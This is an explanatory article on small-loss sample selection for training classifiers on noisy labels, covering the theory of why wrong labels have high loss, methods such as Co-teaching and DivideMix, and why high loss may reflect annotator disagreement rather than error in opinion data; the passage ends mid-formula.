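# Small-loss sample selection for noisy labels, and why high loss does not mean a wrong label in opinion data

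## Wrong labels, differing opinions and the loss of a single example

Small-loss sample selection is a family of methods for training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on data in which some of the labels are wrong. During training, the loss measures how badly the classifier's prediction fits each recorded label. Small-loss methods treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled and high-loss examples as suspect, and they drop, down-weight or relabel the suspect ones. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on photographs, where each picture is supposed to have one right label. It is less clear what a high loss means when people label material on which their opinions differ.

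An annotator (a person who labels data) might mark a photo of a cat "dog", and one annotator in four might call an online comment hateful. A trained classifier is likely to give both labels a low probability, so a loss-based filter may flag both. The label "dog" is plainly wrong, but the annotator who chose "hateful" may have clicked the wrong button or may have read the comment carefully and meant it.

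### The loss of one example

For each input, a classifier outputs a probability for every possible label, and the probabilities add up to 1. The usual penalty in training is the cross-entropy loss. For one example it is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

loss = −ln p

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gives that label 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

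The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the recorded label. Suppose the cat photo belongs to a dataset with ten categories and is labeled "dog". A model that gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. A model that has learned nothing and gives each category 0.1 has the same loss. So does a model that gives 0.1 to the comment's recorded label, "hateful". A filter that uses only the loss cannot distinguish these cases.

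Training adjusts the model's parameters, a small batch of examples at a time, to lower the average loss. One full pass through the training data is an epoch, and training usually takes many. After enough epochs, a large network can fit even wrong labels. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model matches its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Song, Kim and colleagues, cites an experiment in which networks fitted an entire training set no matter what share of its labels the experimenters had corrupted. Once a network has fitted the wrong labels, the label "dog" on the cat photo has a low loss too. The rule therefore works best with losses measured in the early epochs, when networks have mostly fitted the correct labels.

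### How a right answer becomes a wrong label

Label noise is the usual name for recorded labels that differ from the right answer. The standard way to describe it is a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of each true class ends up with each recorded label. Here is an invented one for three classes:

| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
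| Cat | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Under class-conditional noise, the probability of each recorded label depends only on the true class, as given in the table. Every cat photo has the same 18% chance of being labeled "dog", whether it is sharp or blurred. In symbols, for an input x, P(recorded j | true i, x) = P(recorded j | true i). The simplest version is symmetric noise, in which a label is wrong with a fixed probability and all the wrong classes are equally likely. Researchers often add class-conditional noise to data to test their methods. *Drainage* (2025), for instance, follows a common recipe for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photos in ten categories, and changes a set share of "cat" labels to "dog" and of "truck" labels to "automobile".

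Under instance-dependent noise, some members of a class are more likely to be mislabeled than others. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce this noise by degrading the images. As they lower the contrast of one dog photo, the fur, snout and ears disappear until only a silhouette remains, which could pass for a black cat. "Cat" is an understandable mistake for the degraded photo, but it would be a strange one for the original.

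Human labeling mistakes depend on the particular image as well as its true class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers labeling each image. They then sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar appearance and estimated how often each cluster received each wrong label. Under class-conditional noise, the five clusters of a class would have the same rates, apart from chance variation. The estimated rates differed far more than chance would explain. Wrong labels are more common on misleading images, which are also the hardest for a model to classify.

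### Errors and opinions

Everything so far assumes that each item has a right answer, so its recorded label is either right or wrong. Dataset builders make the same assumption when they collect several individual labels for an item and keep one aggregated label, usually by majority vote. The majority label is the one most annotators chose, and a minority label is an individual annotator's label that differs from it.

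About 18% of the individual photograph labels that Wei and colleagues collected were wrong, and a majority vote among the three workers cut that to 9%. The same vote would label the online comment "not hateful", and the fourth annotator's "hateful" label would be lost. If the builders keep the individual labels instead, the comment appears in the training data four times, three times as "not hateful" and once as "hateful", and each copy has its own loss.

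Whether that vote has removed a mistake depends on why the fourth annotator disagreed. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators, whether they come from subjectivity, an unclear item or an item with several acceptable answers. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both hold, when often they can. Plank distinguishes this variation from annotation errors, such as slips of attention. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and variation as differing labels given for valid reasons. In practice, they show annotators their own explanations again later and ask whether they still stand by them.

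Those two categories are coarse. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation, and arrived at five sources of trouble:

- Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions, perhaps from fatigue.
- Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open.
- Impossibility: the item itself does not contain enough information.
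- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or feelings.
- Identity: the label comes from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering a question about human preferences.

All five can produce the same unexpected label in a finished dataset, but they need different remedies. Retraining annotators may reduce errors, but it will not restore information missing from a photo. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the task was the more likely cause.

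In text, it is easy to confuse an item that lacks information with one that divides people. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I hate boomers". The sentence's meaning is clear, but people differ over whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target, and more context would not settle that.

Whether a label is wrong also depends on the question annotators were asked. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for no more agreement than chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.20 in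 the personal group, 0.78 in the guideline group and 0.15 in the third group. The lone "hateful" on the comment could therefore be a misapplied rule under detailed guidelines, but a valid answer to "do you feel this is hateful?". If a dataset reports the labels without the question, its users can't tell which it is.

Nor do tasks divide neatly into those with errors and those with opinions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put both into one statistical model. The label that annotator i believes to be right for item j is

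μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the shared reading of the item and δ_ij is that annotator's stable departure from it. The label that the annotator actually records depends on this belief, but also on the difficulty of the item, the annotator's habits and passing lapses such as distraction. Their illustration is a task of judging offensiveness. One annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two occasions, another calls it inoffensive on both, and each stands by the judgement on review. That is variation. In the same task, an annotator marks "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive once, then marks it inoffensive and disowns the earlier label. That is an error, and in a table of labels it looks just like the opinion.

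The data that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected contain both wrong labels and differing opinions. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed the explanations. They had given 878 labels, counting each different label once per item, and on review 129 of these lost the support of everyone who had given them. Removing those labels lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so disagreement remained after the errors were taken out. The items came from a collection that deliberately gathered cases on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the proportions will not hold for ordinary data.

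Photographs can also have more than one reasonable label. Some pictures in CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but crowdworkers tend to write "man". Wei and colleagues point out that "man" counts as noise when compared with the official label, although both the man and the fish are in the picture. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preference data, in which people judge which of a language model's answers is better, contain legitimate differences over matters such as accuracy, brevity and tone. These data also contain errors, because people misclick and misread instructions.

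### Two inferences in one rule

According to Li and Wang's *Beyond Small-Loss* (2026), many methods for noisy labels are based on the small-loss criterion, the idea that examples with a smaller training loss are more likely to have correct labels. Applying this criterion to a suspect example involves two inferences.

1. A high loss means that the recorded label was improbable to the model.
2. An improbable label is a wrong label.

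The cross-entropy loss on an example gives the probability the model assigned to its label, since p = e^(−loss). A loss of 2.303, for instance, always means a probability of 0.1. Inferring that an improbable label is wrong is more disputed. That inference requires an item with one right answer and a model whose probabilities track that answer when the loss is measured. Both conditions can hold for the cat photo if the model is reasonably trained. But if the annotators who labeled the comment were giving their own views, there is no single right answer for the probabilities to track. A low probability for "hateful" then suggests that few annotators apply the word to comments like this one, but it doesn't show whether this annotator made a mistake.

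Even on standard benchmarks, labels to which a model gives low probability are often correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) flagged labels in ten well-known datasets by comparing the probability a model gave to the recorded label with the highest probability it gave to any other label. This comparison is closely related to the loss but not identical to it. Five people then reviewed each flagged example that the team checked, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the recorded label. By that test, an average of 51% of the flagged labels were errors, with about 90% for a set of sound recordings and about 20% for CIFAR-10.

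That test is a majority vote, and on opinion data it can count disagreement as error. One of the ten datasets consists of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method flagged 1,310 of these labels, and 725 of those counted as errors. In 552 of the 725 cases, no answer had a majority among the five people who checked the label.

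## Why wrong labels tend to have high loss

When each item has one right answer, wrong labels tend to have higher losses than correct ones. One explanation is that networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual exceptions, so for a while they give wrong labels low probabilities. The other explanation leaves out training and derives the probabilities an ideal model would give. Both depend on assumptions about the data, and the small-loss rule can fail when those assumptions are false.

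### Patterns before exceptions

Large networks can eventually fit wrong labels too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that training on entirely random labels took longer than training on the true ones by only a small factor. If networks learned all labels at the same pace, correct and wrong labels would have similar losses throughout training, and the small-loss rule would be useless.

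*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether networks learn real data the way they learn random data. It compared CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST with copies that had random labels in place of the real ones or random pixels in place of the images.

In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch 100 times, each time with new starting parameters and a new order of examples. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On random pixels, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. They suggest that the easy examples in real data fit simple patterns, which a network reliably learns within the first epoch.

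Another of their experiments is closer to the small-loss rule. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and tracked accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones. Over the same period, the network's decision rule became much more complicated, as measured by the share of images for which a change too small to notice would alter the predicted class. Of the techniques they found to slow memorization, the most effective was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It held back the fitting of random labels with little harm to accuracy on real data.

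Arpit and colleagues inferred the order of learning from overall accuracy. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked the mislabeled images directly. They changed a set share of MNIST labels to random wrong digits and trained a small network for 200 epochs. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled images after five epochs, and the wrong label for at most 3%. Memorization started around epoch 12. By epoch 200, the network predicted the wrong label for 98% of the mislabeled images, and its accuracy on test images had fallen from a peak of 96.5% to 66%.

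They also measured how well the loss picks out wrong labels. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged each example's loss over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs:

| Share of labels that are wrong | First 10 epochs | First 25 epochs | First 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
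| 20% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

The average over 50 epochs still works when few labels are wrong, because it includes the early epochs, when the losses were far apart, but it is much less useful when 80% are wrong. These scores are probably close to the best case, since the digits are easy to classify and the errors were random. Separation also depends on the model. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on the outputs of DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose parameters stayed fixed. The classifier's loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%.

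### Why the gap closes

The loss gap closes because of how examples influence training. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trace this to one term in the gradient, the quantity that determines how each update changes the parameters. For each example and class, the term is

p − y

where p is the probability the model gives the class, and y is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. The further the model's output is from the recorded label, the harder the example pulls on the parameters.

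At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so each recorded label, right or wrong, pulls with a strength of about 0.9. Because most labels are correct, the combined pull is toward the true classes. The network gets better at recognizing them, even in photos with wrong labels.

Now suppose the network has learned the classes, and gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on correctly labeled photos but only 0.02 on mislabeled ones. The losses are 0.05 and 3.91, so this is when the small-loss rule can most easily tell the two groups apart. It is also when the wrong labels have the most influence on training, because each one pulls with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.05 for each correct label. Among 100 photos with 40 wrong labels, the wrong labels have a total pull of 39 and the correct labels 3. If training continues on all the data,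 the network memorizes the wrong labels, and their losses fall toward those of the correct labels.

Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier separating two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. They also observed it in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, extended the theory to a small nonlinear network with two classes. They proved that training reaches a point at which every correct label has a loss of at most ln 2, or 0.693, and every wrong label has at least that. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to a probability of one half, so at that point the network favors the true class for every example, whatever its recorded label. A cutoff at ln 2 would then separate correct labels from wrong ones perfectly.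 The proof assumes that labels are flipped at random and that each input combines a fixed signal for its class with random noise. It gives no practical way to calculate when training reaches this point on real data, but Han and colleagues suggest using the peak of validation accuracy as a guide.

Networks do not always learn patterns first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and made some of the answers wrong. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. They also fitted the whole training set long before they could solve new sums. On a task like this, a low loss early in training does not indicate that a label is correct.

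Liu and Lu's result is less worrying for image classifiers. They computed each update from the entire training set rather than from a small batch. They argue that each wrong label then gets a larger share of the improvement because there are fewer wrong labels. When they trained a network this way on MNIST with 5% wrong labels, it matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch. After the second, the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. An epoch is a single update in full-batch training, so the reversal had ended by the second update. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear with the small batches that most people use.

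The timing explanation is also weaker when the errors form a pattern, because a network can learn a pattern early if many examples share it. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran a version in which they changed 40% of the labels of each digit to the next digit, so that many 3s were labeled "4". After one epoch, the network already predicted the recorded wrong digit for 21% of the mislabeled images. It was predicting the next digit for part of each class, whether or not a particular image was mislabeled, and this alone would have produced a figure of 19%, so it had not memorized the wrong labels. The ideal-model argument shows how strong such a pattern has to be before the rule fails.

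### What an ideal model would output

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, consider a model that minimizes the expected cross-entropy loss over all the data the noisy labeling process could produce, rather than over one finite training set. They assume that every input has one true class and that the noise is class-conditional. Here is an invented transition matrix for the example:

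| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

**Step 1: the ideal model outputs the probability of each recorded label.** Take one dog photo. The labeling process records it as "dog" with probability 0.7, "cat" with 0.2 and "fish" with 0.1. If q_k is the probability of recorded label k and the model outputs p_k, the expected loss on this photo is

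−Σ q_k ln p_k

This sum is smallest when p_k = q_k for every class. A model that outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.802. A more confident one that outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.972, because its loss is high whenever the recorded label is "cat" or "fish". The ideal model's output is therefore P(recorded k | x), the probability of each recorded label given the input.

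**Step 2: that probability is an entry in the transition matrix.** In general, the probability of a recorded label is a sum over the possible true classes:

P(recorded k | x) = Σ_i P(true i | x) · T_ik

where T_ik is the entry in row i and column k. Since each photo has only one true class, a single term of the sum remains. For every dog photo, the ideal model outputs the "dog" row of the table.

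**Step 3: the loss is minus the logarithm of that entry.** The "dog" column holds the entries for photos with the recorded label "dog". For a real dog, the entry is 0.7 and the loss is 0.357. For a cat, they are 0.2 and 1.609, and for a fish, 0.1 and 2.303. The correct label has the lowest loss because the diagonal entry is the largest in its column.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every diagonal entry is larger than all the other entries in its row and column, then under the ideal model a correct example always has a lower loss than an incorrect one with the same recorded label.

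The ideal model's top prediction is the true class for every input if and only if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. The ranking of losses also depends on the columns, so a model can classify every input correctly and still give a wrong label a lower loss than a correct one. Suppose annotators label dogs as "dog" 40% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fish" 30%, and label cats as "cat" 55% of the time and "dog" 45%. The diagonal entries are the largest in their rows, so the ideal model classifies both animals correctly. But a dog labeled "dog" has a loss of 0.916, while a cat labeled "dog" has a loss of 0.799, so the small-loss rule would select the mislabeled cat first.

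### When the order reverses

Suppose annotators give 60% of each class the label of one other class, so that 60% of cats are labeled "dog" and only 40% of dogs keep their correct label. Among the photos labeled "dog", the real dogs have a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.916 and the cats have a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The small-loss rule would keep the cats and discard the dogs. A better model would not help, because even the ideal model gives the cats a lower loss.

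The reversal depends on how the errors are distributed across classes, not on the overall error rate. With ten classes, if 60% of the labels are again wrong but the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong label has a probability of only 0.067. Its loss is 2.708, compared with 0.916 for a correct label. The correct label has the lowest loss as long as it is more common than each of the other labels, even if most labels are wrong.

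### How far from ideal a model can be

A real network only approximates the ideal model, and Gui and colleagues calculate how large the error can be. Suppose each probability the network outputs is within ε of the ideal one. For two examples recorded as k, one correct and one whose true class is j, the correct example still has the lower loss if

ε < ½ (T_kk − T_jk)

With entries of 0.7 and 0.2, the wrong label has the higher loss as long as each of the network's probabilities is off by less than 0.25. If they are off by 0.1 in the worst direction, the correct label gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3. The loss gap shrinks from 1.253 to 0.693, but the wrong label still has the higher loss. If they are off by 0.25, both labels could get 0.45, which would leave no gap.

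Memorization takes a network far outside this limit. Once a network has memorized the label "dog" for a certain cat photo, it gives that label a probability near 1, where the ideal model gives 0.2. Training for longer does not keep bringing the network closer to the ideal model, because the ideal model minimizes the expected loss over all possible noisy data, while a memorizing network minimizes the loss on the particular labels it was given. The ideal-model argument therefore still needs the timing explanation, because the network has to come close enough to the ideal model at some point between the first updates and memorization. Gui and colleagues expect that after a warm-up, an initial period of ordinary training, the limit holds for only some of the examples. That is enough to pick out a small set of mostly correct labels, but not to sort the whole dataset.

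### Loss distributions on CIFAR-10

To test the theory, Gui and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of artificial noise, at rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. They averaged each example's loss over all 120 epochs, because the loss fluctuated a lot from one epoch to the next.

Uniform noise replaced the chosen labels with random ones from all ten classes. Even when 60% of labels were replaced, the true class received 46% of the labels and each wrong class 6%, so the theorem's condition held. The losses formed two clear groups, and correct and wrong labels were fairly well separated at all four noise rates.

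Pairwise noise changes a share of each class's labels to the next class in a fixed circular order. The theory's condition holds only when that share is below 50%. At 30% and 40%, correct labels generally had lower losses than wrong ones, but the two groups were less distinct than under uniform noise. At 50% and 60%, many wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones, as the theory predicts.

The weaker separation at 40% also fits the theory. Under uniform noise at that rate, the relevant entries are 0.64 and 0.04, so the network's probabilities can be off by up to 0.30. Under pairwise noise, the entries are 0.6 and 0.4, and the limit is only 0.10.

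Structured noise affected only classes that look alike. Some trucks were labeled "automobile", some birds "airplane" and some deer "horse", and some cat and dog labels were swapped. At noise rates of 50% or more, the condition failed for some of these classes, and some wrong labels again had lower losses than correct ones.

This last kind of noise also shows why the theorem compares only examples with the same recorded label. Some classes had no errors and others had many, so their typical losses differed and a single loss cutoff treated the classes unequally. At a noise rate of 40%, choosing the lowest-loss examples within each recorded class, rather than from the whole dataset, raised the share of correct labels among the chosen examples from 92% to 95%.

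Gui and colleagues also trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the noisy data. More data should bring a network closer to the ideal model, and as expected, it widened the loss gap and made the selected labels cleaner. The experiments support the theory's predictions about which losses are higher, but not its exact numbers, because the averages include late epochs in which the networks were already memorizing. The noise was also artificial and class-conditional, so the experiments could not test what happens when noise is not class-conditional.

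### What the rule needs

Taken together, the two explanations give a checklist for anyone who wants to treat high-loss labels as wrong:

1. Each input has one true label. The cat photo meets this condition, but the online comment that divides its annotators may not.
2. Correct labels dominate. Each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is larger than every other entry in its row and column. An overall error rate is not enough to establish this, but rechecking a small random sample of labels gives a rough estimate of the matrix.
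3. Within a true class, errors do not depend on the particular input. The crowdworkers whom Wei and colleagues hired to label CIFAR-10 broke this condition, because they made more mistakes on misleading images.
4. The comparison is between examples with the same recorded label.
5. The model has trained for long enough to learn the classes, but not for so long that it has memorized the errors. The peak of validation accuracy is a rough guide to when that is.

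## How selection methods turn losses into decisions

Ranking labels by loss leaves two choices open: where to draw the line, and what to do with the labels above it. Selection methods differ mainly in these choices, but most of them follow the same five steps:

1. Warm up: train on all the data for a few epochs.
2. Score: compute each example's loss, or a number related to it.
3. Split: separate a trusted part of the data from a flagged part.
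4. Act: drop the flagged labels, reduce their influence or replace them.
5. Repeat: train on the result and score the examples again.

### When to stop warming up

The warm-up has to end after the model has learned the classes but before it memorizes the wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out that ending it too early or too late makes the selection worse.

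*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) warmed up the network for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. This warm-up worked when the label errors were random. When the errors followed a pattern, such as deer labeled "horse", the network fitted them during the warm-up and most losses fell to near zero. *DivideMix* therefore added a penalty for confident predictions to the warm-up loss, which spread the losses out again.

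### Keeping a fixed share

Suppose ten examples have these losses after the warm-up:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 1.6, 2.1, 2.8

The simplest method keeps a fixed share of the labels, starting with those that have the lowest loss. Keeping 70% retains the first seven labels and drops the last three. Keeping 60% would also drop the label with a loss of 0.45, although the model gives it a probability of 0.64. Keeping 80% would also keep the label with a loss of 1.6, which has a probability of 0.20. The user has to choose the share, usually from an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

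Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built an influential early method on this kind of split. The share it keeps in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share it eventually drops. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate, which they assumed they knew. With 40% noise, the method keeps 96% of the examples in the first epoch, 80% in the fifth and 60% from the tenth onward. The gradual schedule takes the place of a separate warm-up.

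Co-teaching ranks the examples within each batch of 128, which assumes that every batch has the same share of wrong labels. At a noise rate of 40%, a batch contains 51 wrong labels on average, but about a third of batches would have fewer than 46 or more than 56 by chance. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* and add that the noise rate of real data is hard to estimate.

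Repeating the selection can also compound its errors, because training on a wrongly labeled example lowers its loss and makes it more likely to be selected again. Co-teaching therefore trains two networks with different starting parameters. In each batch, each network selects its lowest-loss examples, and the other network trains on them. This helps only if the two networks make different mistakes.

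Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on pairwise noise, with 45% of each class labeled as the next class. On MNIST, Co-teaching classified 87.6% of test images correctly, compared with 80.9% for a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects its own examples, and 56.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching reached 72.6%, MentorNet 58.1% and ordinary training 49.5%.

The results depended heavily on τ. Here is the MNIST accuracy for different values, again with 45% of the labels wrong:

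| Share of examples dropped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22.5% | 66.7% |
| 33.8% | 77.9% |
| 45% (the noise rate) | 87.6% |
| 56.3% | 97.9% |
| 67.5% | 69.5% |

Dropping a larger share of examples than the noise rate worked much better, probably because some wrong labels always have low losses. Dropping still more left the network with too little data. So even a user who knows the exact noise rate does not know the best share to drop. The accuracies in the table were also measured on correctly labeled test images, which someone with a noisy dataset may not have.

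### Fitting two groups of losses

A mixture model estimates the share from the losses themselves. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) computed the loss of every training example after each epoch and treated the losses as a blend of two probability distributions, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each loss is to belong to each group and updating the size and shape of the groups to match.

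Once the two groups are in place, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label with loss ℓ belongs to the high-loss group:

P(high | ℓ) = s_high f_high(ℓ) / [s_low f_low(ℓ) + s_high f_high(ℓ)]

Here s is the share of examples in a group, and f(ℓ) is the height of that group's curve at the loss ℓ.

For the ten losses above, a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves puts 70% of the examples in a group with mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.13. The other 30% are in a group with mean 2.17 and standard deviation 0.49. For the loss of 0.45, the two terms are

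- low group: 0.7 × 0.415 = 0.291
- high group: 0.3 × 0.0017 = 0.0005

The probability that it belongs to the high group is 0.0005 / 0.2915, or about 0.2%. For the loss of 1.6, the low group's term is practically zero and the high group's is 0.3 × 0.414 = 0.124, so the probability is practically 100%. DivideMix normally flags a label when its probability of belonging to the low group is below 0.5. In this example, the cutoff is a loss of about 0.67. The result is the same as keeping the lowest 70%, without anyone having to supply that figure.

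The shape of the curves is also an assumption. Arazo and colleagues preferred beta distributions, which can be lopsided, because the losses of correct labels pile up near zero. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, beta distributions separated correct from wrong labels better than Gaussians did. But Li and colleagues found that beta distributions failed when the errors followed a pattern, and used Gaussians in DivideMix. The better choice seems to depend on the kind of noise, which is usually unknown.

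The mixture's probabilities only estimate whether a loss belongs to the higher group. The method assumes that this group consists of wrong labels. The mixture is almost certain to flag a label with a loss of 1.6, even though the model gives that label a one-in-five chance.

A Gaussian mixture with two groups always has a higher-loss group, even when all the losses are small. If all ten losses were a tenth as large, the model would give every recorded label a probability of at least 0.75, so it would agree with all ten. The mixture would still flag the same three labels, with the same probabilities of belonging to the higher-loss group, because dividing every loss by ten changes only the scale. The flagged labels could be errors, belong to blurred photos or record minority opinions.

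This can reduce accuracy when few labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, Arazo and colleagues' full method reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training. The method includes mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, but mixup alone reached 74.4%. Most of the drop therefore came from the parts they added to mixup, including the label correction.

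Li and Wang saw a similar drop with DivideMix when they trained DINOv2-based classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without adding label noise. DivideMix averaged 62.1% accuracy across the classes, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The mixture model may not cause the whole gap, because the original labels may contain some errors and DivideMix does more than split the data.

The comparison with ordinary training is very different when many labels are wrong. When Arazo and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, their method's final accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 26.3% for ordinary training.

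### Averaging over epochs and ranking within classes

Co-teaching and DivideMix use only the current loss. Gui and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the two refinements from their CIFAR-10 experiments, which are averaging each example's loss over epochs and ranking examples within each recorded class. It trains a network on all the data, keeps the examples with the lowest average losses in each class, and then trains on those. It selects examples only once.

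One test on CIFAR-10 compared Co-teaching with a method that combines averaging with ranking within classes. Both kept a share of the samples equal to 1 minus the noise rate. Under structured noise at a rate of 40%, 94.96% of the labels the combined method selected were correct, against 90.58% for Co-teaching. Only half the classes had errors, so about 80% of all labels were correct before selection. Ranking within classes accounts for about 3 points of the lead, and averaging for the rest.

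Under uniform noise at 50%, 94.65% of the labels the algorithm selected were correct, compared with 92.25% for Co-teaching. In this setting, ranking within classes improved on averaging alone by only 0.06 points. Such ranking helps most when some classes have many more errors than others.

In practice, Gui and colleagues recommend keeping fewer labels than the noise rate suggests. If a share η of a class is wrong, they keep a share equal to the larger of 1 − 1.2η and 0.8(1 − η), before any adjustment to balance the classes. For a class with 40% noise, that is 52%. Keeping fewer labels is consistent with the Co-teaching results on MNIST, but this rule requires a noise rate for every class, which is harder to estimate than a single overall rate.

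Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses training dynamics, the record of a model's outputs across epochs. It gives each example two scores. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives the recorded label over E epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities:

confidence = (1/E) Σ p_t

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (p_t − confidence)²]

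Suppose one label has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in two epochs, and another has 0.98 and 0.02. Both have a confidence of 0.5, but their variabilities are 0 and 0.48. Their average losses also differ, at 0.69 and 1.97, because the logarithm makes the loss large when the probability is very low. Low confidence with low variability means the model gave the label a low probability throughout training. High variability means the probability moved around, which the average alone does not show.

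Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested many such scores on images and tables of data. No score was best everywhere. The most dependable one first averages the model's probabilities over all epochs, then compares the recorded label with its strongest competitor:

margin = ln(highest average probability of any other label / average probability of the recorded label)

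A positive margin means that the model gave another label a higher probability than the recorded one. The margin can distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones in some cases that have the same loss. If a model gives "cat" 0.9 and the recorded label "dog" 0.1, the margin is ln 9, or 2.20. If it gives all ten classes 0.1, the loss is the same but the margin is 0. However, the margin can't distinguish a labeling error from a difference of opinion. It is also 2.20 if a model gives "not hateful" 0.9 and the recorded label "hateful" 0.1, even though that label may reflect the annotator's opinion.

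### What happens to the flagged labels

The simplest action is to drop the flagged examples, as Co-teaching does. This works only if enough data remains, and it discards the inputs along with the labels, even though a photo with a wrong label can still be useful for training.

Another option is to reduce an example's influence. One version of the algorithm by Gui and colleagues does this even for the labels it keeps, in case some of them are wrong. An example with average loss ℓ gets the weight

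weight = exp[−κ (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)]

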